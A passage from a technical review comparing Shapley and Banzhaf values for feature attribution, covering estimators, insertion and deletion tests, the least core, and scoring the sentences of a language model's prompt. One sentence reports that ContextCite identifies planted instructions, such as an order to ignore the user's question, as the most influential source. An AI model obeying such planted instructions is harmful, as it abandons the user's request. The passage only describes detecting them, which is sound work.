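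Kernel Banzhaf, the method of Liu and colleagues, reuses every evaluation and also corrects for the imbalance by fitting the least-squares surrogate to the sampled coalitions, which estimates all the features' effects together. If v is additive with v(none) = −v(all), the regression has no leftover error, and about n suitable coalitions are enough to recover the scores exactly. In general, the error depends on how far v is from the best surrogate. Whenever the method draws a coalition, it also adds the complement, the set of all the features left out. This paired sampling cancels anything in v that is the same for a coalition and its complement, including any constant.

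The researchers compared the three estimators on eight datasets, using 20 evaluations per feature and 50 runs. The table shows the median relative squared error, which is the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared true scores.

| Dataset | Features | One feature at a time | Sample reuse | Kernel Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 |
| Adult (census income) | 14 | 0.0116 | 0.0482 | 0.0006 |
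| Bank | 16 | 0.0169 | 0.0512 | 0.0012 |
| German Credit | 20 | 0.0158 | 0.0511 | 0.0009 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.0019 | 0.0496 | 0.0000 |
| BRCA (breast cancer) | 100 | 0.0114 | 0.0533 | 0.0005 |
| Communities and Crime | 101 | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 |
| TUANDROMD (Android malware) | 241 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

Taking square roots gives the typical size of the errors relative to the scores. On Adult, it is about 2% for Kernel Banzhaf, 11% for estimating one feature at a time and 22% for sample reuse. Sample reuse had the largest errors on every dataset, the opposite of Wang and Jia's result. All three methods estimate Banzhaf values, so the table gives no evidence that Banzhaf values are easier to estimate than Shapley values or that they are more faithful.

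### Estimators that serve both rules

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) describes Regression MSR, a method that first trains a simple proxy to predict v(S) from a sample of coalitions. The proxy can be a linear model or a set of decision trees, whose scores can be computed exactly. The method then estimates the scores of the remainder, v minus the proxy, by sample reuse and adds them to the proxy's scores. A good proxy leaves a small remainder and therefore little sampling error. To avoid bias, the method trains the proxy on one part of the sample and estimates the remainder on another.

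The next table shows the average relative squared error on datasets with at least 30 features, using 40 evaluations per feature. OFA ("one-for-all") is an earlier method that reuses samples for any semivalue.

| Estimator | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| OFA | 0.060 | 0.053 |
| Regression MSR, linear proxy | 0.00032 | 0.00015 |
| Regression MSR, tree proxy | 0.000089 | 0.000062 |

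Banzhaf values were somewhat easier to estimate with all three methods, but the choice of estimator mattered far more than the choice of rule. The models in this test were random forests, which probably favored the tree proxy.

The theoretical bounds for estimating the two values are also similar. In *Adalina*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) give one algorithm for all the commonly used semivalues. For both Shapley and Banzhaf values, it needs a number of evaluations proportional to (n/ε²) log(1/δ) to keep the combined error of the scores below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Its memory use grows only in proportion to n. They also prove that paired sampling makes their basic estimator more accurate if v(S) times v(complement of S) is positive on average, which is always the case when the outputs are probabilities above zero.

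*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) presents a method that matched Regression MSR on three smaller problems and beat it on five larger ones, given enough evaluations. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) uses proxy models to score groups of features under either rule. With a good estimator, an analyst thus has little reason to choose between Shapley and Banzhaf values based on the amount of computation alone, except where exact formulas exist. Zhang and colleagues, for example, calculate exact Banzhaf values for the nearest-neighbor classifier with equal votes in time proportional to the number of training examples.

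### Why a stable score can be unfaithful

Stability shows only that a calculation would give a similar result if repeated. As Lin and colleagues note, a method that gives every feature a score of zero is perfectly stable, but such a method is useless. In the classifier by Huang and Marques-Silva, the irrelevant feature's positive score was calculated exactly, so noise did not cause it.

The more stable of the two rules can do worse at a practical task. On 2dplanes, one of Li and Yu's datasets, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.84 for the Banzhaf value and 0.26 for the Shapley value, but the Shapley value was better at finding mislabeled examples, with an F1 score of 0.41 against 0.35. Among binomial semivalues, the most consistent had p = 0.8, while the best at finding mislabeled examples had p = 0.05.

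Scores can also be stable because they are close to zero. Zhang and colleagues found Banzhaf values near zero for the training examples around a test case when most of those examples had the correct label. Like the copies of one feature described earlier, these examples matter as a group but not individually.

Even exact scores can be a poor guide to choosing a set of training examples. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, explain why picking the examples with the highest Shapley values sometimes works no better than picking at random. Two examples that help with different kinds of cases are more useful together than two that help with the same kind, even if all four have equal scores.

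Faithful scores also have to change when the model does. Lin and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and comparing the new scores with the originals, so greater stability is a fault in this test. On wine-quality data, scores from methods that remove features diverged from the originals faster than scores from two gradient-based methods.

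## Tests that remove or restore features

Researchers usually test feature scores by hiding some features and checking whether the model's output changes as the scores predict. The number of features hidden can predetermine whether Shapley or Banzhaf values do better.

### The coalition sizes behind each test

Single-feature removal hides one feature at a time from the complete input and compares each drop in the output with that feature's score. Leave-one-out scores pass this test perfectly because each score is defined as the drop in output when that feature is hidden.

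A deletion test removes features one after another, highest score first, and plots the output. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts with no features and adds them in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. Each test evaluates the model on one coalition of every size.

Correlation tests draw random coalitions S and compare v(S) with the sum of the scores of the features in S. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) uses one version that draws coalitions of a single fixed size, called sensitivity-n, and another that draws coalitions of all sizes.

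The earlier model f = 0.35 x₁ + 1.2 x₂x₃x₄, with a baseline of zeros, shows how much the size matters. Feature 1 scores 0.35 under both rules, while features 2, 3 and 4 each score 0.4 under Shapley's rule and 0.3 under Banzhaf's.

| Coalitions in the test | Correlation for Shapley values | Correlation for Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|
| One feature known | −1 | 1 |
| Two features known | −1 | 1 |
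| Three features known | 1 | −1 |
| All 16 coalitions, equally likely | 0.717 | 0.722 |
| Every size equally likely | 0.838 | 0.838 |

Among coalitions of the same size, the sum of the scores depends only on whether feature 1 is included. Feature 1 scores 0.05 less than the others under one rule and 0.05 more under the other, and a correlation doesn't reflect how small that difference is. The test with three features known is equivalent to removing a single feature.

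When all coalitions are equally likely, the Banzhaf values are the slopes of the additive surrogate with the smallest squared error, so no other scores can achieve a lower error, though the advantage here is very small.

### Why the curves favor Shapley's ranking

In the same model, the Shapley ranking puts features 2, 3 and 4 ahead of feature 1. Adding features in that order gives outputs of 0, 0, 0, 1.2 and 1.55. The Banzhaf ranking puts feature 1 first, which gives 0, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 and 1.55. The Shapley ranking does better on the insertion test because its average output is higher, at 0.55 against 0.52. It also does better on the deletion test, where a lower average is better, with 0.52 against 0.55.

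This result holds more widely. Suppose a model adds up products of separate groups of features, each with a positive coefficient, and the baseline is all zeros. A group of t features adds its coefficient d only when all its members are known, so an insertion order gains nothing by splitting the group up. Moving the group ahead of a neighboring group, with t′ features and coefficient d′, brings d forward by t′ steps and delays d′ by t steps. The area grows if d × t′ is larger than d′ × t, or in other words if

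d/t > d′/t′

But d/t is the Shapley value of each feature in the group, so ranking by Shapley value gives the largest possible insertion area for every model of this kind. The Banzhaf value of each feature is d/2ᵗ⁻¹, which ranks features in large groups too low for this test. *Explaining by Removing* makes a similar but looser argument that insertion and deletion check subsets of every size, as Shapley's formula does.

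Neither ranking gives the best deletion order. Removing feature 2, then feature 1, then the rest does better, giving 1.55, 0.35, 0, 0, 0, an average of 0.38. A ranking by score cannot produce this order, because features 2, 3 and 4 have equal scores, so feature 1 must come before or after all three. The same is true of any rule that gives interchangeable features equal scores.

Li and colleagues argue more generally that ranking features by a weighted average of their marginal contributions amounts to replacing the model with an additive surrogate and finding the best features for the surrogate. They conclude that such scores, including Shapley and Banzhaf values, are generally unreliable for optimizing insertion and deletion results.

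The curves also depend only on the order of the scores, so a deletion test cannot show how much each feature contributed. In *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026), three methods that divided the credit differently tied at 0.980 on a deletion test of a price model because they ranked the features identically. A random order scored 0.666.

### Inputs the model never saw

Hiding features can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. If a photograph with half its pixels blacked out gets a low score for "cat", the model may be reacting to the black areas rather than to the missing parts of the cat.

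Each remedy has a drawback. Blurring the hidden pixels makes the image look more natural, but *Explaining by Removing* points out that large objects such as mountains remain visible. A researcher can train a second model, a surrogate, to estimate the original model's output from incomplete inputs, but the result depends on how accurate the surrogate is. Training a new model on incomplete data avoids strange inputs too, but it measures how much information the features contain, which may differ from how the original model uses them.

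These choices can change the results, so some researchers test several. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) fills hidden pixels with zeros for deletion and with a blurred image for insertion, then subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area. It also repeats the evaluation with other fillings to see how much the results change.

The objection also applies to the scores, since v(S) comes from the same kind of incomplete input. It probably applies more strongly to Banzhaf values. For an image with 64 patches, about 96% of the Banzhaf weight falls on cases where 24 to 39 of the other 63 patches are visible, compared with 25% of the Shapley weight. Banzhaf values therefore depend almost entirely on how the model treats half-hidden images. Shapley values give equal weight to each possible number of visible patches, so nearly complete images count as much as half-hidden ones.

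### The comparison on handwritten digits

*Explaining by Removing* compares Shapley and Banzhaf values directly. It scores the pixels of 100 handwritten digits by their effect on a neural network's loss, a measure of prediction error, combining five ways of filling in hidden pixels with five ways of averaging the effects. It then runs insertion and deletion tests, which have their own three ways of filling in pixels. The curves plot loss, so a smaller area under the insertion curve and a larger area under the deletion curve are better. The table gives part of the results.

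| Filling used in the test | Filling used for the scores | Insertion: Shapley | Insertion: Banzhaf | Deletion: Shapley | Deletion: Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Zeros | 0.134 | 0.176 | 10.29 | 5.64 |
| Zeros | Surrogate | 0.347 | 0.803 | 4.44 | 1.94 |
| Surrogate | Zeros | 0.100 | 0.096 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Surrogate | Surrogate | 0.014 | 0.033 | 3.15 | 0.86 |
| New model | Zeros | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
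| New model | Surrogate | 0.015 | 0.037 | 3.73 | 0.65 |

Across all the fillings, Shapley values did better than Banzhaf values in 27 of 30 comparisons, worse in two, and the same in one. The filling mattered even more than the rule. When the test used zeros, Shapley values calculated with zeros had more than twice the deletion area of those calculated with the surrogate, but when the test used the surrogate, they had less than a sixth as much. Scores therefore tend to do better when the test hides features in the same way as the calculation did.

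Part of Banzhaf's poor showing may come from how the experiment estimated the scores. Another method in the comparison, "mean when included", scores a pixel by the average of v over random coalitions that contain it. If a fair coin decides whether each pixel is included, as in the original version of that method, the exact score is

the average of v over all coalitions + ½ × the Banzhaf value

The first term is the same for every pixel, so the two methods should rank the pixels identically. Yet "mean when included" beat the Banzhaf values in 28 of the 30 comparisons. Either sampling error or a different way of drawing the coalitions must have caused the difference. If it was sampling error, exact Banzhaf values might have come closer to the Shapley values.

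The rules differed less on census data with 12 features. *Explaining by Removing* measured the distance between the lists of scores for 256 people and found that Shapley values were relatively close to Banzhaf values, and about as close to leave-one-out scores and to the effects of adding each feature on its own.

A third experiment ranked 100 genes by how much they helped to identify breast cancer subtypes in 510 patients, then trained new models on the top 1 to 20 genes. Shapley values with a surrogate did best overall, and "mean when included" did about as well. Because this test uses only small coalitions, it is useful for choosing a few genes to measure but gives little evidence about the effect of removing a few genes from the full set.

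### Choosing the weights to suit the test

If a test favors certain coalition sizes, an analyst can choose a semivalue that emphasizes those sizes. *WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) does this separately for each input. It estimates how much each feature contributes at each coalition size, tries about a dozen semivalues, and keeps the one whose ranking does best on the test. The candidates include the Shapley value, leave-one-out, the effect of a feature on its own, and several averages that give more weight to small or large coalitions, but not the Banzhaf value.

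To judge a ranking, the program adds the features in order of the size of their scores, ignoring signs, and sums the remaining errors:

sum, over k from 1 to n, of |f(x) − v(the top k features)|

Here v is the conditional expectation, and a smaller sum is better.

One of Kwon and Zou's examples has the model f = 1.5x₁ + x₂ and two normally distributed features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, whose correlation is 0.6. At the input (1, −2), the output is −0.5. Given only x₁, the expected output is 2.1, which is off by 2.6. Given only x₂, it is −3.8, which is off by 3.3. Feature 1 should therefore rank first, but the Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 2.7 for feature 1 and −3.2 for feature 2, so ranking by absolute size wrongly puts feature 2 first.

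The leave-one-out scores, 3.3 and −2.6, give the right order. This always happens with two features, because the leave-one-out score of one feature is the error that remains when only the other is known. The test is therefore biased toward leave-one-out in such small problems, much as insertion is biased toward Shapley's ranking in sums of products.

Leave-one-out also beat the Shapley value in a linear model with 100 features and a correlation of 0.6 between every pair. The average sum of errors was 1.65 for the Shapley value, 1.49 for leave-one-out and 0.77 for weights chosen separately for each input. Leave-one-out scores had the largest estimation error of the three, so Kwon and Zou prefer to spread the weight over several subset sizes.

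They then tested the method on four regression datasets (abalone, Boston house prices, airfoil measurements and white wine) and eight classification datasets, one of them synthetic. Because real data often contain correlated features with no direct link to the outcome, they added artificial features of this kind to the real datasets, tripling the number of features. The chosen weights always had a lower sum of errors than Shapley's. This was nearly guaranteed, because Shapley's weights were among the candidates and the program used the same measure to choose between them.

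Predictive accuracy is a better test because the program did not choose the weights to maximize it. With the ten highest-ranked features, the airfoil predictions had a mean squared error of 0.53, and Shapley's ranking never reached an error that low. On the fraud data, 14 features were enough for an AUC of 0.995 (1 means the model separates the two classes perfectly), while Shapley's ranking always stayed below 0.995.

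Kwon and Zou plot average curves but do not count how often Shapley's weights were the best choice for an input, so the gain could come from a small improvement on most inputs or a large one on a few. The experiments also do not show whether Banzhaf's weights would have been a good choice, because the program could not select them.

Once the program has the curves, it can choose the weights quickly. On the fraud data, this took 0.18 seconds per input, compared with 20.7 seconds to estimate the contributions. But the resulting scores are harder to interpret. One applicant's score for income might describe the effect of income when little else is known, while another's might describe it when almost everything is known, so a bank could not compare the two scores directly.

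Kwon and Zou accept that the best weights depend on the task. They found that no single method did well both when adding the most important features and when removing them. Their results support choosing weights for a stated purpose, but don't show that Shapley's weights are wrong in general.

### Five parts of a food recommender

Shapley values had a clear advantage when single features were removed from a system that recommends food to households. In *FairFRESH*, Sathvik, Bora and Tejaswini (2026) scored five parts of the system instead of input features: taste, pantry contents, retrieved dietary evidence, popularity and fairness. For each recommended food, v is the estimated benefit to a household member when only some of these parts are active, or zero if the system no longer recommends that food to that person.

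One test used recommendations for 500 simulated households and compared each part's score with the benefit lost by removing only that part. The correlation was 0.763 for Shapley values and 0.597 for Banzhaf values.

The test measures each part's contribution only when the other four are active. With five parts, that case has a weight of 1/5 in the Shapley value and 1/16 in the Banzhaf value. If a part's average contributions with zero, one, two, three and four other parts active were unrelated and equally variable, these weights would produce correlations with the test results of 0.45 for Shapley and 0.12 for Banzhaf. The actual correlations are higher and closer together, presumably because a part that helps in one context tends to help in others. Leave-one-out scores would have had a correlation of 1 because they measure the same contribution as the test.

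The result is therefore good evidence that Shapley values better predict the effect of removing a single part in this system, but poor evidence that they are more faithful in general. A test in which two of the other four parts were active would favor Banzhaf's rule, which gives sets of that size a total weight of 3/8, compared with 1/5 under Shapley's. Sathvik and colleagues also point out that the test removes parts in the same way as the value function, so it checks the scores only against how the system behaves when parts are removed that way.

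The two rules ranked the five parts in the same order on average.

| | Pantry | Taste | Dietary evidence | Popularity | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.246 | 0.121 | 0.103 | 0.082 | 0.064 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.192 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.042 | 0.007 |

Together, the Shapley and Banzhaf values for fairness show that it lowers the benefit on average at some middle size, which an analyst could not learn from either value alone. Banzhaf's rule gives every size at least 5/16 of the weight that Shapley's does, so if fairness never lowered the benefit on average at any size, its Banzhaf value would be at least 5/16 of its Shapley value of 0.064, or 0.020. Its Banzhaf value is only 0.007. If its contribution were the same at all three middle sizes, it would be about −0.02 there and would average about 0.19 at the two ends.

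### Features that help until the picture is complete

An average can also give credit to a feature that lowers the score in the complete input. Nagarajan and colleagues call a feature a contextual distractor for a class if adding it to the rest of a complete image lowers that class's score. Their red-marker experiment, described earlier, used two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The marker was in every dog picture but only 30% of the cat pictures, so it was evidence for "dog".

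For each classifier, they kept 100 cat pictures in which the marker raised the "cat" score when the rest of the visible picture gave weak evidence of a cat and lowered it when the evidence was strong. In ResNet-50, the marker raised the score by an average of 0.35 in the fifth of contexts with the weakest evidence and lowered it by an average of 0.37 in the fifth with the strongest.

As an alternative to averaging, they propose the least core, another idea from cooperative game theory. It divides v(all features) so that the members of every coalition S together receive at least v(S) − ε, with ε as small as possible. The rest of the picture must then receive at least v(rest) − ε, which limits what is left for the marker:

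marker's score ≤ v(all) − v(rest) + ε

The marker's score can't exceed its leave-one-out effect by more than ε. Shapley and Banzhaf values have no such limit.

The least core often contains many solutions. In the model 0.35 x₁ + 1.2 x₂x₃x₄, ε is zero, feature 1 must receive 0.35, and the other three may divide 1.2 in any way that gives none of them a negative score. The Shapley values are one solution, and giving all 1.2 to feature 2 is another. The analyst needs an extra rule to choose among them.

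Both averaging rules gave the marker more credit than the least core did. The table shows the average score of a patch covered by the marker.

| Classifier | Least core | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.041 | 0.220 | 0.076 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.221 | 0.419 | 0.355 |

Nagarajan and colleagues prove that if a feature's average contribution never rises as more of the picture becomes visible, shifting weight towards larger contexts never raises its score. Because the least core doesn't depend on the weights, the feature's excess credit can't rise either.

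The lemma does not determine whether Shapley or Banzhaf values will be higher. It applies only if one rule gives at least as much total weight as the other to the contexts above a size cutoff, whatever the cutoff, and neither rule does. With ten other features, contexts with at least eight known have 27% of Shapley's weight and 5.5% of Banzhaf's, but contexts with at least three known have 73% of Shapley's weight and 94.5% of Banzhaf's.

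The lemma applies to the binomial semivalues, whose contexts grow with p. Nagarajan and colleagues treated the whole marker as one feature and measured how far its score exceeded its least-core score.

| Classifier | p = 0.2 | p = 0.35 | Banzhaf (p = 0.5) | p = 0.65 | p = 0.8 | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.457 | 0.243 | 0.091 | −0.030 | −0.145 | 0.138 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.742 | 1.208 | 0.610 | 0.132 | −0.093 | 0.703 |

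The nearly straight decline in the marker's contribution implies nearly equal Shapley and Banzhaf values only if the decline is also straight when plotted against the number of visible patches. The published plots use the "cat" score of those patches as the horizontal axis instead.

The binomial scores give a more direct check of whether the contribution-by-size curve is straight, because a straight curve would make the score fall by the same amount at each step in p. For ResNet-50, the falls are 0.214, 0.152, 0.121 and 0.115, so the curve flattens somewhat, which puts the Shapley value above the Banzhaf value. The gap between the two values is 0.047 for ResNet-50 and 0.093 for ViT-B/16, or only 8% and 5% of the total change in score between p = 0.2 and p = 0.8. Moving p away from one half therefore affects the marker's credit far more than switching from Shapley to Banzhaf.

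The gap was larger when ResNet-50's patches were scored separately, at 0.220 against 0.076, possibly because a single red patch reveals the marker. Each patch would then add less once another is visible, so its curve would bend even if the whole marker's curve were nearly straight.

The researchers found similar distractors in ordinary photographs. In one picture of a stove, adding the fire to a large visible part of the image lowered the "stove" score from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley value was 3.60, and its least-core score was 0.85. Shapley values exceeded least-core scores for 82.5% of 354 distractors in ResNet-50 and 80.6% of 108 in ViT-B/16. For randomly placed regions that affected the output, least-core scores were higher on average. The experiment did not include Banzhaf values and covered only regions whose effect changed from positive to negative.

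A lower score for a distractor is not necessarily more faithful. The fire helps the classifier when little else is visible, and Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that weighting large contexts too heavily would hide such help. Leave-one-out directly measures whether a distractor does harm in the complete picture. The least core does not show this reliably, since it gave the marker in ResNet-50 a slightly positive score.

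*Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* tested the nucleolus, which selects a single solution from the least core, by deleting features from a model of retail orders. The average change in the output was 0.412 for the nucleolus, 0.380 for Shapley values of the same v and 0.325 for a random order.

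## Attributing a language model's answer to parts of its prompt

A chatbot may rely on only one or two sentences of a long web page to answer a question, and a user who wants to check the answer needs to know which ones. Here the features are parts of the prompt, such as sentences, documents or words, and the user's question always stays in the prompt. The value v(S) is the log-probability the model assigns to its original answer when the prompt keeps only the parts in S.

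A language model writes an answer in small pieces called tokens and gives each one a probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, and v is the natural logarithm of that product. If removing a sentence from the prompt cuts the answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, v falls by 2.3.

Using the logarithm of the probability can by itself bring the Shapley and Banzhaf values closer together. Suppose three sentences each make the answer ten times as likely, together raising its probability from 0.0005 to 0.5. Each sentence adds 2.3 to the log probability whether or not the others are present, so its Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 2.3. If v were the probability itself, each sentence would have a Shapley value of 0.17 and a Banzhaf value of 0.14.

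### Random removals and a sparse fit

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, score the sentences of a prompt as follows:

1. Toss a fair coin for each sentence to decide whether to keep it.
2. Run the model on the shortened prompt and record the probability p of the original answer.
3. Convert p to its logit, log[p / (1 − p)].
4. Repeat with new coin tosses, 32 times or more.
5. Fit an additive surrogate to the results and read its coefficients as the sentences' scores.

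The logit nearly equals the log-probability when p is small, but the two differ for very likely answers. When p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the logit rises by 2.4 and the log-probability by only 0.1.

Apart from how the surrogate is fitted, this method estimates Banzhaf values, with the logit as v. Ordinary least squares on enough such prompts would recover them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead use LASSO, which penalizes the total size of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. With unlimited runs, the penalty would move every Banzhaf value towards zero by the same amount, setting the smallest to zero and leaving the order of the rest unchanged.

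The penalty matters much more when there are few runs. One of their examples has 98 sentences and 32 runs, so infinitely many surrogates fit the data perfectly. LASSO favors the ones with small coefficients, and normally gives at most 32 sentences a nonzero score. This works if the answer depends on only a few sentences. The number of runs needed is then proportional to the number of relevant sentences times the logarithm of the total, so going from 100 sentences to 1,000 requires about 1.5 times as many runs.

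*AttriBoT* (2024) describes the same surrogate as an approximation of leave-one-out scores, but that description is accurate only when interactions are weak or cancel out. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero under leave-one-out. The random removals sometimes delete both, so the surrogate assigns each about half the credit.

### How well the sparse scores work

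Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested their scores on answers by two language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. In one test, they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the answer's log-probability dropped. In another, they measured the rank correlation between the summed scores of random sets of sentences and the answer's actual probability. With only 32 runs, the method matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity.

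They also compared it with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Removing the top-scoring sentences caused a larger drop with the equal-weight scores than with Kernel SHAP's, especially with few runs. This is surprising at first, because the test uses nearly complete prompts, which Shapley's rule weights far more heavily than Banzhaf's does.

Estimation error is a likely explanation. To tell which of two sentences matters more, the program needs prompts that contain exactly one of them. If a fair coin decides whether to include each sentence, half of all prompts do, or about 16 out of 32. If the program draws prompts in proportion to Kernel SHAP's weights, only 19% do when there are 98 sentences, or about 6 out of 32. The result is a good reason to use equal weights when runs are scarce, but it is weak evidence about exact Shapley values.

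The method also ranked planted instructions, such as an order to ignore the user's question, as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Such an instruction usually works on its own, so all semivalues should give it a high score, and this result isn't evidence for one weighting over another.

### A prompt with 101 sentences

For one sentence in a prompt with 100 others, the Banzhaf value gives 96% of its weight to versions of the prompt that contain 40 to 60 of the others, while the Shapley value gives them 21%. Versions with at most 10 or at least 90 of the others get 22% of the Shapley weight and practically none of the Banzhaf weight.

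This difference has no effect if the number of other sentences doesn't matter. When an answer depends on three sentences, adding or removing any of the other 98 doesn't change v, so the scores depend only on how often the relevant ones appear together. The table gives the score of one relevant sentence in several cases, where the full effect on v is 1.

| What the answer needs | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
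|---|---|---|---|
| This sentence alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either of two sentences that repeat each other | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any one of ten such sentences | 0 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Three sentences combined | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| This sentence and at least 80 of the other 100 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.0000000006 |

Shapley and Banzhaf values agree when an answer depends on one sentence or on two that repeat each other, and they differ modestly when the answer combines three sentences. They differ greatly when many documents repeat the same fact, or when the model can use a sentence only if most of the surrounding text is present. In the last case, deleting the sentence from the complete prompt removes the answer, even though the sentence's Banzhaf value is almost zero.

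Repetition causes a further problem when there are few runs. If five sentences state the same fact, a random prompt omits all five with probability 1/32, so there is a 36% chance that 32 runs never test the model without the fact. With ten such sentences, the chance is 97%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their surrogate to fail when many sources contain the same information, and suggest checking it on a few extra random prompts. That check would usually miss the problem too, since random prompts would almost always include at least one of the ten sentences.

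Removing about half of a prompt's sentences can also change what the remaining ones mean. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie. Banzhaf's rule puts nearly all its weight on half-empty prompts, where such changes are common. But short prompts matter for one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' applications, in which the model answers again using only the 2 to 16 highest-scoring sentences. This improved its answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Shapley's rule also gives weight to short prompts, which is relevant when choosing so few sentences.

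### Faithfulness as prompts grow

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) compared both rules on prompts of different lengths. They used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for HotpotQA and for DROP, a set of counting and arithmetic questions about paragraphs. For film reviews they used DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to detect whether a text is positive or negative. They replaced sentences or words with a marker for unknown text instead of deleting them.

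They measure faithfulness by R², the share of the variation in v that a surrogate predicts over 10,000 random prompts. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean of v scores 0. The table gives some of the results. The columns for pairs use the Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap surrogates described earlier. SPEX searches for a small number of important interactions of any size.

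| Task and length | Banzhaf | Shapley | Banzhaf with pairs | Shapley with pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.63 | −19.14 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | −0.31 | – | – | 0.63 |
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | −0.25 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
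| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | −17.31 | – | – | 0.71 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | −0.23 | – | – | 0.55 |

Banzhaf values did better than Shapley values in all 17 groups of prompts. This result was almost certain because the test weights all subsets equally, and Banzhaf values are the best additive fit under those weights. The size of the gap is more informative, but much of it may be unrelated to how the two methods weight subsets.

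Kang and colleagues attribute the poor Shapley results to efficiency, the requirement that the scores add up to the output for the complete prompt. A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose v(S) is the square of the share of sentences kept. Only pairs of sentences interact, so the Shapley and Banzhaf values are identical, at 1/n for each of n sentences. With the best intercept, predictions from these scores have an R² of 0.96 for 10 sentences and 0.995 for 100. If the predictions instead start from v(none), which is zero here, R² falls to −1.0 for 10 sentences and −23 for 100. When half the sentences are present, the scores add up to 0.5 but v is 0.25. That error hardly changes as the prompt gets longer, while v varies less from one random selection of sentences to the next, so R² falls.

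The results for LIME are consistent with this. LIME gives extra weight to nearly complete prompts but doesn't have to match v for the empty or full prompt. Its R² was within 0.02 of Banzhaf's in 16 of the 17 groups. Refitting the intercept for the Shapley values would show how much of the gap comes from the scores themselves. A rank correlation would also avoid the problem, since it ignores the intercept.

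Adding pairs improved the Banzhaf predictions in every group where Kang and colleagues tried it. It also improved the Shapley predictions in every group tested except those of HotpotQA prompts with fewer than 32 sentences, where it made them much worse. On HotpotQA, SPEX's lead over Banzhaf values shrank from 0.49 for the shortest prompts to 0.10 for the longest. But SPEX needs about 31,000 runs of the model for a prompt with 100 sentences.

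### Fewer runs and both scores at once

*ProxySPEX* (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues noticed that when a large group of features interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. Boosted decision trees are good at learning this pattern, so the method trains them to predict the model's output on random prompts and extracts the interactions from the trees. With the settings of their largest experiments, a 100-sentence prompt would take about 5,300 runs. Across four datasets, the method predicted outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a LASSO fit without interactions. It works less well when features interact only as a large group, as in a parity function.

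The extracted surrogate gives both scores without further runs. It uses the Fourier form mentioned earlier, with −1 for a known feature and a weight F(T) for each set T of features. Butler and colleagues give the formulas

Banzhaf value of i = −2 F({i})

Shapley value of i = −2 × the sum of F(T) / (size of T), over all sets T of odd size that contain i

In the earlier model 0.35 x₁ + 1.2 x₂x₃x₄, F is −0.15 for feature 2 alone and −0.15 for features 2, 3 and 4 together. The formulas give feature 2 a Banzhaf value of 0.3 and a Shapley value of 0.4, as before.

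For long prompts, the Shapley values calculated this way deserve less trust than the Banzhaf values. If the full prompt has 100 sentences, the random prompts almost never contain fewer than 20 or more than 80 of them, yet Shapley's rule gives prompts of those sizes about 40% of its weight. The surrogate has to extrapolate to them, and a high R² on random prompts does not guarantee that it does so correctly.

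Butler and colleagues left Shapley values out of their experiments, citing the negative R² in the earlier study. If the intercept caused most of that result, they had less reason to exclude Shapley values.

### Retrieved documents and planted words

Researchers often use Shapley values to score retrieved documents, but nobody appears to have compared them directly with Banzhaf values for this purpose. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compares Shapley values only with leave-one-out. It finds leave-one-out reasonable when compute is limited, but less accurate and less robust than Shapley values.

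*TracLLM* (2025) proves that a relevant text has a positive Shapley value both when any one of several texts is enough to produce the answer and when all of them are necessary. The proof uses the case where the text is added first for the former and last for the latter. The same reasoning shows that the text's Banzhaf value is positive. But with 100 other texts, the Banzhaf value gives almost no weight to the two prompts used in the proof, so a positive score may be far too small to detect in a sample.

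Even studies that compare related methods may not isolate the effect of the weighting. *Jevidence* (2026), for example, lists ContextCite-128 and Kernel SHAP-32 among its baselines. If the numbers refer to runs of the model, ContextCite used four times as many runs as Kernel SHAP.

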